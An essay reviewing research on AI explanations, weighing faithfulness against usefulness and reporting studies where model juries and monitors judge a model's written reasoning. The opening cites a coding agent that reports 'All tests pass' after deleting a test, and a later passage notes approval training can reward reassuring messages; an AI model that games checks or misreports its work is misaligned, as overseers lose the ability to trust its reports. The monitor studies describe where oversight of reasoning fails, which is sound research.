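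A true explanation can still mislead through what it omits, as when the coding agent reports "All tests pass" after deleting a test. *Three Modern Roles for Logic in AI* (2020) describes how even a reason that fully settles a decision can mislead in this way. Suppose a university admits applicants with good grades if they also passed an entrance exam or have a parent who studied there. For an applicant with all three, "good grades and a pass in the exam" is a true and sufficient reason, but it leaves out that the university would have admitted them without the exam because of their parent. If some of the sufficient reasons for a decision involve a protected feature and others don't, that decision is unbiased, but the system is certain to make a biased decision about someone else.

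An explanation that leaves out the parent may be enough for an evaluator who only has to approve this one admission, but an evaluator whose feedback will train the system needs to know about the parent.

### Explanations that open into further detail

One way to address harmful omissions is to start with a short statement and let people open the detail behind it. Blanc and colleagues' algorithm makes this possible for a decision tree that is too large to build. A tree that asks about 20 features may have over a million endpoints, but any one case passes through at most 20 questions, and the algorithm works out only that path. It can also show the first few layers of the tree, or everything below a chosen point. These views can't contradict one another because they all come from the same tree, but the tree is only a close approximation of the model.

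This helps most when the evaluator already knows which case looks suspicious. If the tree gives a bad answer at one of its million endpoints, someone who checks 20 random paths has about a 0.002% chance of finding it. Software would have to point people to the paths most likely to matter.

The short statement also has to be sound, because people use it to decide what to open. A wrong green check mark, like those in the last experiment by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, could discourage people from opening the step that contains the error.

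### A jury with the right answers

The argument so far depends on the assumption that people could judge the agent well if they could read a faithful explanation. Li and colleagues tested this assumption in two case studies, published in November 2026. They distinguish faithfulness from monitorability. A behaviour is monitorable for a particular kind of monitor, which can be a person or another model, if that monitor can use the written reasoning to detect the behaviour in new cases more accurately than a simple baseline does.

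In the first study, a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model looked for security holes in code, and the researchers looked for signs that its written analysis matched its computation. Small classifiers could detect from the model's activations whether the analysis included steps such as identifying a vulnerability, but classifiers given only the text did about as well. The researchers then suppressed the activation pattern associated with identifying a vulnerability. This changed 15 of 59 verdicts, compared with 5 to 11 when they suppressed random patterns.

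A jury of three OpenAI models then judged 59 analyses. The jurors saw the code, the reasoning, the model's answer and a reference answer, and decided by majority vote. A human expert had labelled the same analyses:

| Expert's label | Jury: incorrect | Jury: partly correct | Jury: correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect (16) | 4 | 11 | 1 |
| Partly correct (12) | 3 | 7 | 2 |
| Correct (31) | 8 | 9 | 14 |

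The jury matched the expert in 25 cases, an accuracy of 0.42. A monitor that called everything correct would have scored 0.53. The jury also fell below this baseline on analyses by two larger models.

One of the model's mistakes shows why a faithful explanation may not be enough. In the programming language C, a null character marks the end of a text. The model claimed that a null character in the middle of a text would make a program set aside too little space for copying it. This is wrong because the functions that copy the text stop at the same null character as the function that measures it. All the jurors accepted the claim. Even if the model's written analysis recorded its thinking perfectly, a reader would need to know C to see the error. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) says more generally that explanation methods, by default, explain the model and not the world.

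The score of 0.42 probably understates the jury's performance, because the researchers deliberately included a disproportionate share of cases that the monitor got wrong. The baseline is also a poor reviewer, since it approves all 16 incorrect analyses, while the jury rated only one of them fully correct. When the researchers counted only whether an analysis was fully correct, the jury scored 0.66 against the baseline's 0.53, but the difference was not statistically significant. A jury with models from three companies did better on this measure, but one of its members gave a usable vote on only 15 of the 59 analyses.

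A second expert with the same information agreed moderately with the first (a kappa of 0.56), while the jury's agreement with either expert was only about 0.15. People could therefore use the material better than these models, and newer models might also do better. The study didn't establish that the analyses were faithful. The experiment on activations gave borderline evidence, and the researchers could compare the verdicts before and after in only 36 of the 59 cases. But the study does show that a monitor can fail for reasons unrelated to faithfulness, since the jury had everything it needed to compare the analysis with the right answer. A developer who blamed such failures on unfaithful reasoning might make the model write more, when the problem was the monitor's ability to use what it read.

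### A monitor that didn't need the reasoning

In the second study, the same DeepSeek model answered 398 multiple-choice questions with and without the professor hint, a line claiming that a Stanford professor favoured a particular wrong answer. In 48 cases, it answered correctly without the hint and switched to the professor's answer with it.

The monitor, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, then received the question, the reasoning, the answer and the answer key, and classified whether the hint had changed the answer. It was right in all 22 cases, half of which were controls where the model had kept the correct answer.

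The researchers also looked for the place in the network where the hint took effect. They copied activations from the run without the hint into the run with it, and measured how far the model's preference for the right answer returned. For example, if the right answer leads by 4 points without the hint and trails by 2 with it, a change that gives it a 1-point lead has restored half the difference. They ran seven tests of this kind. A broad search found some promising places, but follow-up tests didn't confirm them. About 73% of the reasoning traces in the selected cases mentioned the professor, but a mention doesn't show that the trace describes how the hint worked.

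The monitor succeeded although nobody had established that the reasoning was faithful, but it may not have used the reasoning at all. In every changed case the model gave the professor's wrong answer, and in every control it gave the right one, so a rule that only compared the answer with the key would also have scored 22 out of 22. An evaluator without an answer key couldn't use that rule, and the study doesn't show how well the monitor would work for them. The 22 cases were also unusual, because the researchers had chosen them for a strong response to copied activations. The researchers found no compact mechanism, but that doesn't make the reasoning unfaithful. The effect may be spread across the network, or their methods may have missed a compact mechanism.

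Li and colleagues therefore want researchers to report which links they have tested between the computation, the reasoning, the answer and the monitor. They give the example of a university that uses this model as a tutor. On their evidence, the university could use the monitor to flag swayed answers in cases like those tested, but it could not present the reasoning to students as an account of how the model reached its answers.

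### Faithfulness first or use first

Researchers who put faithfulness first argue that an explanation is valuable as evidence. *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!* (2023) distinguishes justifications, which are good reasons for a decision, from explanations, which are the actual reasons. It argues that explanations should give people grounds to decide whether to trust a model, not compel them to trust it. Developers who choose explanations because people find them intuitive may end up with ones that look right whatever the model did. An evaluator learns nothing from a reassuring message that a careful agent and a careless one would both produce. Training on approval makes this worse, since it can reward the agent for reassuring people.

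Researchers who prioritise usefulness argue that a faithful explanation can be no help to the person who has to act on it. *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (Meske, Brenne and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI that recommends a change in medication. Its explanation might list age at +0.12, blood pressure at −0.08 and kidney function at +0.15. These numbers may be accurate, but a nurse needs to know why the change makes clinical sense. If the explanation instead said that the patient's weak kidneys would clear the drug too slowly, the nurse could check this against the patient's records and a drug handbook. It would be a good reason for a lower dose even if the AI had reached its recommendation in another way.

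Meske and colleagues favour plausibility in context over exhaustive detail "where appropriate", and they intend their approach to complement faithful methods. They also ask who is responsible when an easily understood but imperfect explanation informs a serious decision. Their design principles draw on earlier theory and on work with six nursing staff and six AI experts. They illustrate the principles with mock-ups, so there is no evidence yet that explanations designed this way would help nurses catch more errors.

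In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026) asked ten people how they recognise fake product reviews, then had a language model explain a detector's verdicts in those terms, such as whether a review describes a real experience. In a test with 166 people, these explanations scored higher than highlighted words for understandability, satisfaction, trust, persuasiveness and support for decisions. But the scores were people's own ratings, and a persuasive explanation is an advantage only when the verdict is right. If the detector relied on statistical patterns in the words, an explanation that says it noticed a lack of personal experience is false.

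*Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) warns that convincing but badly chosen explanations can lead people to follow wrong outputs, and that unfaithful or overly complex ones can make people distrust good outputs.

The two views conflict less once we consider what the evaluator has to judge. A nurse who must approve one dose needs reasons she can check against the patient's condition. If her approval also trains the AI, the developer needs to know whether the AI adjusts the dose for kidney function or lowers it for everyone over 70. Either rule can recommend the right dose for this patient, and the nurse's approval would reinforce whichever one the AI used.
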